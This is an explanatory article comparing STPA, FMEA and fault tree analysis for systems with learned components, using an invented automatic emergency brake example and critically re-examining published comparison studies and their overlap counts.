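# Comparing STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis on systems with machine-learned components

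## The three methods and what each counts as a finding

In safety engineering, hazard analysis means working out, before a system goes into use, how it could cause harm. Three especially well-known methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis (FTA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) traces FMEA, the oldest, to a 1949 weapons procedure. *CORSICA Task 4.1 Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for nuclear plants, dates FTA to 1962 and STPA to 2002.

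Engineers devised FMEA and fault tree analysis for mechanical and electrical equipment. Many systems now also contain learned components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. Researchers have begun to apply two or all three of the methods to one such system and compare the results, usually by counting findings. A finding is one entry in a method's output. The counts are hard to compare because an entry is a different sort of thing in an FMEA, a fault tree and an STPA.

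An invented example shows the difference. Its numbers are also invented, and it is far simpler than the braking systems in the published case studies. In a car with an automatic emergency brake, a camera sends pictures to a learned detector, which reports any pedestrian in them, and a radar covers the same stretch of road. A conventionally programmed controller applies the brakes if either source reports a person in the car's path. To avoid false alarms, the controller acts on the detector's reports only after they show the person in ten successive camera frames.

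### FMEA: from the part to its effects

An FMEA team first lists the system's parts and what each part is for. For each part, the team records the failure modes, which are the ways the part can fail to do its job, along with the cause of each failure mode and its effect on the rest of the system. The team may instead list the steps in a procedure, such as treating a patient. Teikari calls the analysis of parts product FMEA and the analysis of steps process FMEA. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), guidance from the German car industry association VDA, divides the work into seven steps: planning, structure, functions, failures, rating, improvement and documentation.

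For the rating, the team gives each row three scores, by convention from 1 to 10: severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. The last one runs backwards, since a 10 means that existing checks would almost never catch the problem in time. The risk priority number is the product:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Three rows for the emergency brake might look like this.

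| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | Does not report a pedestrian who is in the picture | Few night-time pedestrians in the training data | No brake command from the camera side; car may hit the person | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Learned detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Human figure on a poster | Car brakes hard for nothing; car behind may hit it | 7 | 5 | 5 | 175 |
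| Camera | Sends no picture | Corroded connector | Car depends on the radar alone | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |

The team works down the list from the top, decides on remedies, such as adding night-time training images, and rates the rows again. The scores serve mainly to rank the rows. A row rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, the same as a row rated 2, 4 and 5, even though the first failure could kill someone and the second is a nuisance.

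Each row also starts from a single failure. Thomas counts this among the method's main limits, because an accident that needs two failures at once has no row. For example, the table above has no row for the detector and the radar both missing the same person, which is a serious hazard.

### FTA: from the accident back to its causes

Fault trees deal with exactly such combinations. The analyst picks one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards through its causes until reaching basic events, which need no further splitting. Logic gates join the levels. Under an AND gate all the events must happen for the event above to follow; under an OR gate any one of them is enough. A small tree for the emergency brake:

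- **Top event: the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path** (OR)
  - B: the brakes do not respond to the command
  - C: the controller's hardware fails
  - No report of the pedestrian reaches the controller (AND)
    - R: the radar misses the pedestrian
    - The camera side reports nothing (OR)
      - D: the learned detector misses the pedestrian
      - K: the camera sends no picture

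If the events under a gate are independent of one another and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of the event above is

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The second formula is one minus the probability that none of the events happens. Suppose that, for each pedestrian the car meets, B and C each have probability 0.0001, R has 0.1, D has 0.02 and K has 0.001. The camera side then reports nothing with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.999, or about 0.021. The AND gate multiplies this by R's probability of 0.1, which gives 0.0021, and the top gate adds the contributions of B and C, for a total of about 0.0023. The car would fail to brake for roughly one pedestrian in 435.

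The same tree, written as algebra with a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND, is

Top = B + C + R × (D + K) = B + C + (R × D) + (R × K)

The four terms on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. B and C are each a cut set alone, and the other two are the pairs {R, D} and {R, K}. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. If the events are also rare, the sum of these products is close to the exact probability of the top event. Teikari calls this sum the first-order approximation; the full formula corrects for cases in which several cut sets occur together. Here the sum is 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.002 + 0.0001, again 0.0023. The pair of detector and radar accounts for almost nine-tenths of it, so an engineer with money to spend on this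 car would know to spend it there.

That advice depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers at first assumed that the primary and backup seals of a rocket joint were independent, but cold and mechanical pressure caused both to fail in 1986. Similarly, a detector and a radar may both miss a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van. Such correlated errors are a persistent problem for fault trees that include learned components.

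The probabilities are also a concern. According to VDA, nobody has statistically sound failure probabilities for software, so analysts mostly use software fault trees for their structure and leave out the arithmetic. The developers of a learned detector, however, can measure how often it misses people in a set of test pictures. The 0.02 above could come from such a test, but it would then hold only for roads that resemble the test pictures. The tree also has nothing beneath D. If the analyst treats the detector as a sealed box, it should carry the fault tree symbol for an event left undeveloped because information is lacking.

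### STPA: from the control loop to its bad commands

STPA treats safety as a control problem. One part of the system issues commands, another carries them out, and information about the result returns to the first. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, sets out four steps.

STPA analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For the emergency brake, the loss is death or injury, and two hazards are enough: the car comes too close to a person ahead (H-1) or to a vehicle behind (H-2). "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, because it describes only one part of the system. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

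The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. In the example, the brake controller sends a brake command to the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and wheel sensors report its speed. The detector and the radar supply information about people ahead. The analysis also considers the controller's control algorithm, which is the set of rules by which it chooses a command, and its process model, which is the representation of the world to which it applies those rules, for instance "road clear, speed 50 km/h".

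In the third step the analysts go through every command in the diagram and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four types:

1. The controller does not give the command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and the command leads to a hazard.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
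4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas hold that the list is provably complete, with commands of the wrong strength or direction falling under the second type. Each unsafe control action has to state its situation, since a command that was unsafe everywhere would never have been in the design. Two for the brake controller:

- **UCA-1:** The brake controller does not give the brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car is about to pass the last point at which braking would avoid a collision (H-1).
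- **UCA-2:** The brake controller gives the brake command when the road ahead is clear and another car follows closely (H-2).

Each of these unsafe control actions can be restated as a requirement. For example, UCA-2 becomes "the controller must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a car is close behind."

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or why the brakes might not carry out a safe one. Both scenarios under UCA-1 assume that the radar has failed to separate the person from a row of parked cars.

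- **Scenario 1 (UCA-1):** It is night and the pedestrian wears dark clothes. The training data held few such people, the detector reports nobody, and the controller's process model shows a clear road.
- **Scenario 2 (UCA-1):** The detector finds the pedestrian in nine frames out of ten, which is all that its specification demands. The controller waits for ten frames in a row. If misses fall independently, a given run of ten is unbroken with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the command often comes too late to help.
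- **Scenario 3 (UCA-2):** The detector reports the life-size figure on a bus-stop poster. The controller's rules let it act on either source alone, and it brakes although the radar shows nothing there.
- **Scenario 4 (no unsafe control action):** The controller gives the brake command in time and the brakes do not respond.

Several comparisons add a fourth method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team pairs guidewords such as "more" or "less" with properties such as "flow" to list ways the system could depart from its intended operation.

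### One missed pedestrian, three entries

All three analyses include the detector missing a person at night. In the FMEA, it is a failure mode with its own row and a score of 280. In the fault tree, it is basic event D, which causes harm only if R also occurs. In the STPA, it is a cause in Scenario 1, which falls under UCA-1, which in turn falls under H-1. The number of findings in the example could be reported as three for FMEA, as one (the top event), four (the cut sets) or five (the basic events) for FTA, and as two (the hazards or the unsafe control actions) or four (the scenarios) for STPA. Depending on what is counted, any of the three methods could have the most findings.

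The counts also depend on choices that have little to do with how much danger the analysts have found. An FMEA team that splits the detector's failure mode by cause, into darkness, fog and unusual clothing, has three rows instead of one. Cut sets multiply faster. Teikari gives a fault tree for two water pumps, each with four ways to fail, in which eight basic events produce sixteen minimal cut sets because every failure of one pump pairs with every failure of the other. In STPA, the count depends heavily on how the analyst draws the diagram. Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that mistaking a command for feedback does little harm, since the same problem will turn up in the next step as a cause. That is fair if the aim is a safe design, but the mistake changes the number of unsafe control actions. The same missed pedestrian is an unsafe control action if the detector's report appears in the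 diagram as a command, and part of a loss scenario if it appears as feedback.

The methods also treat safeguards differently. In the fault tree, the radar reduces the contribution of the detector's misses by a factor of ten. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so an unsafe control action stays on the list whatever backup exists. The rule that either the detector or the radar may trigger the brakes creates the AND gate in the fault tree, so the tree shows only the rule's benefit. The rule can also cause braking for posters, but analyzing that would need a second tree with its own top event.

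Studies often report overlap, the share of findings that two methods have in common, which depends on a judgement about which findings match. In the example, FMEA and STPA agree if both analyses only have to mention the detector missing a person at night, but they have no findings in common if a match requires the same entry, with the same situation and consequences. A study that gives each method a single analyst also puts FMEA at a disadvantage, because the smallest workable team in Teikari's table is four people for FMEA and one for FTA or STPA.

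### Four types of cause, and two standards

The type of problem each method finds is a better basis for comparison than the raw count. Four terms cover most of what the studies report.

A **component failure** occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires, such as when the camera goes dark or the brakes do not respond. An **interaction hazard** arises from how parts work together, and can occur even if every part meets its specification. In Scenario 2, for example, the detector may miss one frame in ten and the controller may wait for ten good frames, and only the combination is dangerous. A **control flaw** is a defect in a controller's rules, picture of the world or feedback that leads to unsafe commands, such as the rule in Scenario 3 that lets the controller ignore the radar. A **functional insufficiency** occurs when a function works as built but not well enough for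 the situation, such as when a detector cannot find people in fog.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, especially for a learned component. Scenario 3, for example, combines a control flaw with a functional insufficiency. Whether a missed pedestrian counts as a component failure depends on the detector's specification. If the detector must report every pedestrian within 40 metres, each miss is a failure. But most misses are allowed if it only has to report pedestrians in at least 90% of frames, and they then count as functional insufficiencies. Two research teams can therefore classify the same finding differently without either making a mistake.

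Road-vehicle engineers work with two international standards that make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm from faults and malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that are unsafe without any fault because they perceive, interpret or decide badly. VDA lists insufficient training data as one cause of SOTIF problems and excludes technical software errors, such as invalid memory access. A car's failure to detect a pedestrian therefore falls under ISO 26262 if a damaged memory chip altered the detector's stored numbers, and under ISO 21448 if the numbers are intact but the detector was trained on too few pictures.

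### What theory leads one to expect

Defenders of STPA expect it to find more interaction hazards and control flaws than the older methods do. Leveson and Thomas write that studying a system's parts separately works if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them. Software-heavy systems violate both conditions. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The noise from the legs was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, and it is hard to name a component that failed. Thomas draws scenarios that begin with a failure and scenarios that are unsafe as two overlapping circles. Analysts who look only for failures spend time on some that are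 harmless and miss the unsafe scenarios in which no component fails.

On this view, STPA should lose nothing in exchange, because its lists of causes also include ordinary breakdowns, such as the one in Scenario 4. Teikari, who reviewed the methods and had no stake in any of them, agrees that in theory STPA should be able to find what FMEA and HAZOP find, and more. Leveson and Thomas go further and state that in every evaluation so far, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. They developed the method, and they cite presentations at their own university's workshops as support. Four years earlier, Teikari had noted that few applications of STPA had been done without Leveson or her students.

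Defenders of FMEA and fault tree analysis reply that a team can also record such things in an FMEA worksheet or a fault tree. In its advice on software, VDA tells FMEA teams to look for incomplete requirements, incomplete interface definitions and faulty transitions between states. Its list of typical causes for software fault trees includes wrong specifications, communication errors between modules and timing problems, and it allows human error as a basic event. The older methods can also produce scores and probabilities, which STPA does not, and VDA advises anyone who wants a risk priority number from an STPA to carry out an FMEA as well.

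Both sides can be right, because one is describing what a method has room for and the other what it prompts people to look for. Teikari complains that FMEA offers no guidance on finding failure modes, so the result depends on the team's experience, and he says much the same about choosing top events in FTA. STPA provides four types of unsafe control action and a long checklist of causes. In the ten-frame rule example, an FMEA team that lists only the boxes in the design (camera, detector, controller, brakes) will rate each of them, find that the detector and controller both meet their specifications, and move on. If someone on the team insists on a row for the connection between detector and controller, "reports arrive with gaps" will be one of the first failure modes they write there.

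## Controlled experiments and earlier comparisons on conventional systems

Researchers can test whether a method leads people to find more by randomly assigning participants to methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran such an experiment at the University of Stuttgart, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They knew of no earlier experiment comparing STPA with FMEA or fault trees. The experiment used three systems without learned components: a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and the collision avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

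### The Stuttgart experiment

The analysts were 21 students, 16 of them on a master's programme in information technology and five in the last year of a bachelor's degree. Five had some background in safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the students at random into three groups of seven (A, B and C) and rotated the groups through the methods and systems:

| System | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
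| Train doors | C | B | A |
| Anti-lock brakes | B | A | C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A | C | B |

Each group first heard a one-hour lecture on safety engineering. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, mostly practical exercises, followed by two hours for the analysis. At the end, the members compared their individual results and agreed on a common list. The participants did not know the hypotheses.

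The lists contained software safety requirements, which are statements of what the software must or must not do to keep the system safe. The experiment measured effectiveness by recall and coverage. Recall was the number of requirements a method produced, divided by the total from all three methods. Coverage was the same fraction for types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing input or wrong output. The students also recorded their time and answered twelve questions about how applicable, understandable and easy each method was.

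| Average over the three systems | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

(The paper's text gives lower coverage figures for FTA and FMEA, 0.30 and 0.60, because it quotes the medians as means.)

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested the differences with an analysis of variance, then compared each pair of methods. The table below gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equal. They set the significance threshold at 0.05.

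| Measure | FTA and FMEA | FTA and STPA | FMEA and STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Time | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Applicability | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Understandability | 0.675 | 0.347 | 0.176 |
| Ease of use | 0.707 | 0.137 | 0.064 |

STPA was more effective than FMEA and FTA but took longer than either, and FMEA was slightly more effective than FTA. The students also rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA, although the paper's abstract reports no difference in applicability between the two.

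Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that the older methods are more efficient, but they measure efficiency only in minutes. The average share of the requirements found with STPA was 36% larger than with FMEA, and the analysis took 23% more time, so STPA yielded slightly more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their 120 minutes and might have found more without the deadline.

### Separating the method from the analyst

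Suppose one engineer does an FMEA of a system, another does an STPA of it, and the STPA has twice as many entries. STPA may be the better method, or the second engineer may be more thorough. Having one engineer do both analyses removes the difference between engineers, but what the engineer learns from the first analysis helps with the second. Analyses of different systems are even harder to compare, because one system may have more ways to go wrong.

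The rotation in the Stuttgart experiment addresses most of these problems. Every group used every method once, so an unusually able group would have raised the results of all three methods. Between them, the groups also applied every method to every system. Random assignment made it less likely that the groups differed in some unmeasured way. With seven people each, the groups were also large enough for a proper FMEA. The case study of emergency braking by Sulaman and colleagues had two analysts, too few for differences in skill to average out.

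Although the experiment had 21 participants, its effectiveness result depends on only nine lists, three for each method, because each group handed in one list per task. The published mean, median and standard deviation are enough to work out the share for each list: about 0.400, 0.455 and 0.474 for STPA; 0.300, 0.316 and 0.364 for FMEA; and 0.182, 0.211 and 0.300 for FTA. STPA therefore had the largest share on every system. The gap was smaller for types of requirement. FMEA covered 80% of them on one system, which matched STPA's best result.

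The paper's three p-values for effectiveness match those from an uncorrected t-test on each pair of methods, using the spread of all nine shares. This test doesn't account for the higher chance of a false positive across three comparisons, so the p-values are weaker evidence than they look. After multiplying each by three, a common correction, only the p-value for STPA versus FTA stays below 0.05.

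There is also a problem with recall, because the three averages add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if two groups had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Either no requirement appeared on more than one list, which is hard to believe, or the total was the sum of the lists' lengths. In the second case, recall measures only how long each list was and cannot show whether the STPA groups found the same requirements as the fault tree groups.

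The choice of measure may also have helped STPA. Students can turn an unsafe control action into a software requirement by slightly rewording it, but with a fault tree they have to work out what each basic event implies for the software. The types used to measure coverage came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. The paper describes no check on whether the requirements were correct or important, so trivial requirements counted as much as vital ones.

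Abdulkhaleq and Wagner name the use of students as a limitation, though they argue that most were close to junior engineers. Inexperience probably matters more here than in most experiments, because people who have never analysed a braking system need STPA's prompts more than those who have analysed many. The gap could well be smaller among professionals.

### The claim that STPA finds everything and more

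The experiment could not test the stronger claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. A much-cited source for that claim is a study of a Japanese spacecraft. Kim and Lundteigen (2018) cite the study in *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems*, a set of slides from a Norwegian university, for the statement that "STPA found everything identified in fault tree analysis".

The study is *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014). It concerns the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned craft that carried supplies to the International Space Station, and the claim appears in its abstract in almost the same words. *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, an earlier conference paper by Ishimatsu, Leveson and four of their seven co-authors, shows how they first made the comparison.

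The Japanese space agency, JAXA, had already used fault trees in developing its HTV cargo craft, and a NASA board had reviewed the results. After the first flight in 2009, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, JAXA and a Japanese space contractor applied STPA to the craft's capture by the International Space Station. During capture, the craft waits ten metres below the station, the crew switches off its thrusters, and a robotic arm takes hold of it. The team found eight types of hazardous control behaviour and traced the causes of one, in which the craft drifts out of the arm's reach, the crew does not reactivate it in time, and it could hit the station.

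The STPA team then matched these causes to the branches of the fault tree for the same phase. Five of its fourteen headings had a counterpart in the fault tree, and every cause in the fault tree fit under one of those five. The nine headings without a counterpart included delayed commands, wrong advice from the ground, and a crew that believes the craft is active when it is not. These nine are mostly the interaction hazards and control flaws that STPA's defenders expect it to find.

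The result that STPA missed nothing is less impressive because two of the five shared headings, component failures on the station and component failures on the craft, are very broad. Under them, an STPA counts as covering every broken part in the fault tree without naming any. The matching was stricter for the fault tree. "Visual monitoring missing or inadequate" is among the nine headings credited to STPA alone, although the example given, a frozen monitor, is a component failure on the station.

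It also matters whether the STPA team already knew the fault tree's results, which Ishimatsu and colleagues do not report in the conference paper. JAXA had the fault trees and employed two of the six authors, so the team could have known them. If it did, finding the same causes again proves little. The nine additional causes were apparently not new to the project, since Ishimatsu and colleagues report that the craft's design and operating rules already dealt with them, although their conclusion lists confirming this as future work. The fault tree was only one part of JAXA's safety work, which also included a joint hazard analysis with NASA and a set of flight rules, one of which gave the crew 99 seconds to capture the craft before they had to reactivate it.

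### Checking against real events

A comparison is more convincing if it checks the methods' results against problems discovered independently of them. Leveson and Thomas mention cases in which analysts did not know that an accident had happened and only STPA found its cause. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger project of this kind for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had emerged in operation, which neither the experts nor the earlier teams had known about. According to the report, the experts had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

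That is good evidence that STPA can add something to a standard assessment, but poor evidence that it could replace one. When the standard methods catch a flaw, engineers fix it before the aircraft flies, so a test built on problems from operation consists mostly of flaws those methods missed. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and some of the findings are opinions, such as most participants' belief that STPA would have caught the faults of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably.

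### A stall warning system

Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) applied three methods in turn to an aircraft system that shakes the pilot's control column when the wings are about to lose lift and pushes the column forward if the pilot does not react. They started with functional hazard assessment (FHA), which lists the ways an aircraft's functions could fail and rates how severe each failure would be, then used FTA, and then STPA. *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, their paper for the systems engineering body INCOSE, reports what each method found that the others did not.

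FHA produced 8 failure conditions, FTA 12 minimal cut sets and STPA 31 unsafe control actions. Nanda and colleagues report that 70% of the STPA findings correspond to something in the FHA or the fault trees and that nine are new. According to their results table, STPA missed two items that only FHA found and three combinations of faults that only FTA found.

None of these numbers is very reliable. The 12 cut sets cover only two top events, while the STPA covers the whole control structure. Three of the 31 unsafe control actions repeat three others, with the same command, type and hazard and a slightly different safety constraint. The paper says FHA and FTA missed two timing problems. One is an error in the measured angle between the wing and the airflow, with no warning to the pilot, but the paper's own summary of the FHA includes the same error and rates it catastrophic. The STPA version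 adds only that the error happens during extreme manoeuvres. The same people did all three analyses, with STPA last, so they began the STPA knowing what the other two had found.

### Systems with learned components

A limited search found no controlled experiment on a system with a learned component, though it did not cover work from 2025 and 2026 separately. The closest study found was *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a case study that includes neither FMEA nor fault trees. It compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process and the finer-grained functions of the learned component. DeepSTPA identified more hazards, causes and remedies, largely because its diagram contains more control actions to examine, but it was more complex and took longer.

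## Case studies of automatic emergency braking

At least two studies apply more than one method to a car's automatic emergency brake, the kind of system in the invented example above: *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) and *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021). Neither study indicates that the object detector was a learned component, so both are best read as earlier results on conventional systems.

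Sulaman and colleagues published their comparison online in 2017 and in a journal issue in 2019. It includes both analyses in full and a table of the entries that the researchers considered equivalent, so anyone can redo the count.

### One braking system, two analysts

The system warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. A radar, a camera and motion sensors feed an object detection unit. A collision controller combines this unit's output with readings from the car's own sensors, such as speed and steering, and estimates the probability of a crash. If the driver ignores the warning, a brake controller calculates the necessary pressure and applies the brakes, while a torque controller cuts the engine's power. If the driver presses the pedal harder during automatic braking, the system switches off for that situation.

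Sulaman and colleagues took this description from patents and published papers, although Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) call the work an industrial case study in a short conference summary with the same title. They note that object detection can be very simple or very complex, assume the simple version, and then treat the radar, camera and sensors as a single unit. The learned component of a modern car would be inside that unit, and neither analysis examines the unit's internal workings.

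The STPA predates the 2017 paper, which credits it to Sulaman alone. However, *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) reports that Sulaman and Abbas did it together and that their two co-authors reviewed it. The analysts had at most five years' experience in the field. They already had a detailed diagram of the system and, working part-time, took one week to find the unsafe commands and two more to find the causes.

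Armin Beer, a testing consultant with about 20 years in industry, did the FMEA. He had previously applied the method to railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. He worked from the same documents as the STPA analysts but did not see their results. Nobody measured his time precisely, but he and Sulaman estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same amount of time.

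Beer did not know the STPA results, which is a strength of the comparison, whereas the people doing the STPA in the stall warning study already knew what the other methods had found. Sulaman and colleagues also had no stake in either method, and they point out that people who helped develop STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

The weakness is that each method had its own analyst, so differences in the results could come from either the methods or the analysts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, by contrast, rotated their student groups through the methods. Beer's FMEA includes an attacker posing as a sensor and a system that keeps restarting because of sporadic software defects, neither of which appears in the STPA. FMEA may have led him to these problems, but one would also expect a veteran software tester to think of them.

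### Twenty-one entries and twenty-two hazards

Beer's FMEA has 21 entries and the STPA has 22 hazards. The severity ratings are also similar, with 15 of Beer's entries in the top two of his five levels and 16 of the STPA hazards rated catastrophic. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results but complemented each other, since neither found every hazard on the combined list.

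They use the word "hazard" loosely. They quote Leveson's definition, under which a hazard is a state of the whole system, but then count items that name a faulty part, such as "System dysfunction due to failure of object detection system". They also count each of Beer's failure modes as a hazard. Below, "hazard" means an item on their STPA list, and "entry" means a row of the FMEA.

The totals are similar partly because of how the STPA was done. It covers 14 "commands or events", but at least five of these are reports rather than commands: the object detection signal, the readings from the car's own sensors, the vehicle status, the object status and the accelerator position. The STPA handbook classes such signals as feedback, and faults in them as causes of unsafe control actions. Checking whether each signal could be missing or wrong is close to doing an FMEA of the connections between components.

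The two lists differ sharply in how they rate object detection failures. The STPA rates both a missing and a wrong detection signal as catastrophic. On scales of 1 to 5, Beer gave the entry "erroneous radar and camera" a severity of 3, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 2. The resulting risk priority number is 18 out of a possible 125. Only the entry for the attacker has a lower number, and a failed warning display has the same one.

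The severity rating is hard to defend. Beer recorded the effect as the driver getting no warning, but the automatic brake depends on the same detector and would not react either. The other two scores may have been reasonable for the simple detector in the paper, but they would not carry over to a learned detector, which can miss frequently in conditions that the test pictures do not cover. An engineer working down this list from the top would reach the radar and camera almost last.

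### How large is the overlap?

A diagram in the paper shows 30 hazards, of which 9 were found by STPA alone, 13 by both methods and 8 by FMEA alone. The table of equivalent entries also has 30 rows, but 11 contain only an STPA hazard, 11 contain a match and 8 contain only an FMEA entry.

Two of the 11 matched rows account for the difference, because each pairs one STPA hazard with two FMEA entries. For example, the hazard that the transmission does not shift down matches one entry about the transmission and another about the torque controller. The matched rows therefore contain 11 STPA hazards and 13 FMEA entries. The diagram shows an overlap of 13, which leaves 9 of STPA's 22 hazards unmatched, but the table lists 11 unmatched hazards.

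The published figures therefore support at least four answers to how far the methods agree. Of the numbers below, Sulaman and colleagues report only the totals in the diagram. The rest are recounted from the table.

| What the fraction measures | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Common hazards among all hazards, from the diagram | 13 / 30 | 43% |
| Matched rows among all rows, from the table | 11 / 30 | 37% |
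| STPA hazards that have a match in the FMEA | 11 / 22 | 50% |
| FMEA entries that have a match in the STPA | 13 / 21 | 62% |

The fractions measure different things, and all are correct except that the diagram's 13 mixes two units. A company that has an FMEA and is considering an STPA would want the 50%, since it means that half of the STPA's hazards would be new. A company that has an STPA would want the 62%, since it means that an FMEA would add eight entries. By any of the four figures, "similar results" describes the lists' length and general character much better than their contents.

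### Which entries count as a match

All these figures also depend on how the items were matched. Sulaman, who had worked on the STPA, drafted the table, and Beer reviewed it. Beer added one match, between incorrect brake pressure caused by a missing accelerator signal and a software defect in the brake pressure calculation. The two analysts therefore disagreed on at least one of a small number of pairs, and both knew which method had produced each item.

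The most important pair to check for learned components is STPA hazard 1b and FMEA entry 5, both of which the table lists as unmatched. Hazard 1b is a malfunction caused by incorrect input from the object detection system, and its listed causes include a malfunctioning camera or radar. FMEA entry 5 is erroneous output from the radar and camera.

Hazard 1b and FMEA entry 5 should also count as a shared finding, since both involve wrong output from the detector. Their effects differ, because hazard 1b ends in a collision and entry 5 in a driver who gets no warning. But the table matches hazard 1a, in which object detection fails altogether, with FMEA entry 6, in which the object recognition device fails, even though their effects differ in the same way.

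The same rule, that two items match if they concern the same part and the same kind of fault, suggests four more pairs:

| STPA hazard | FMEA entry | In the published table |
|---|---|---|
| 1b: wrong input from object detection | 5: radar and camera give wrong output | Neither has a match |
| 2a: the car's own sensors fail or give wrong values | 4: the car's own sensors send wrong signals | 2a matches entries 1 and 2; entry 4 has no match |
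| 3a: the collision warning is missing | 3: the warning display fails | Entry 3 matches 3b, a warning that stops too soon; 3a has no match |
| 7b: the collision assessment is wrong because the estimator malfunctions | 1: the estimator gives a wrong collision probability | Entry 1 matches 2a; 7b has no match |
| 9a: the brake signal is missing because the brake controller fails | 7: the brake controller does not activate the brakes | Neither has a match |

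A stricter reader could reject the table's pairing of hazard 10a, a missing signal to apply the brakes, with entry 20, frequent restarts of the whole system. Restarts could interrupt a brake signal, but they could interrupt every other signal too. The next table shows how much these decisions change the result.

| Matching rule | STPA hazards with a match | FMEA entries with a match |
|---|---|---|
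| Published table without 10a and 20 | 10 of 22 (45%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Published table | 11 of 22 (50%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Published table plus 1b and 5 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Published table plus all five pairs | 15 of 22 (68%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |

The share of STPA hazards that also appear in the FMEA can range from under half to over two-thirds, even when neither analysis changes. The range would probably be wider if people outside the project matched the hazards.

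The looser rule makes the remaining differences more informative. Of the seven STPA hazards still without a match, three concern unnecessary automatic braking: the collision controller raises a false alarm, the brake controller sends a false signal, or the brake system itself produces one. The closest entry in Beer's worksheet is a collision avoidance system that keeps running when it should stop, which the table pairs with a different STPA hazard.

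The FMEA could have included false braking. The paper uses false brake activation as an example of a failure mode when explaining the method, but no row of the worksheet contains it. The STPA grid required the analysts to consider what would happen if each signal came at the wrong moment, and they entered unneeded braking there. Omitting false braking from the FMEA would matter more with a learned detector, which can report a person who is not there.

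Beer's FMEA has two entries with no counterpart in the STPA under any reasonable matching rule. In one, the brakes fail to switch from automatic to manual operation, and in the other they fail to switch back. Beer gave both a risk priority number of 80, the highest on his list. The STPA includes a reset signal for a driver who brakes in response to the warning, but it has no separate item for this handover.

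### The unit of counting

The STPA total of 22 depends on how findings are counted. Sulaman and Abbas made a table of 14 signals and the ways each could go wrong: missing, wrong, too early, too late, out of sequence or stopped too soon. In the published table, 41 cells contain a harmful outcome. A team following the STPA handbook would list each of these as an unsafe control action, and could have reported about 41 findings instead of 22.

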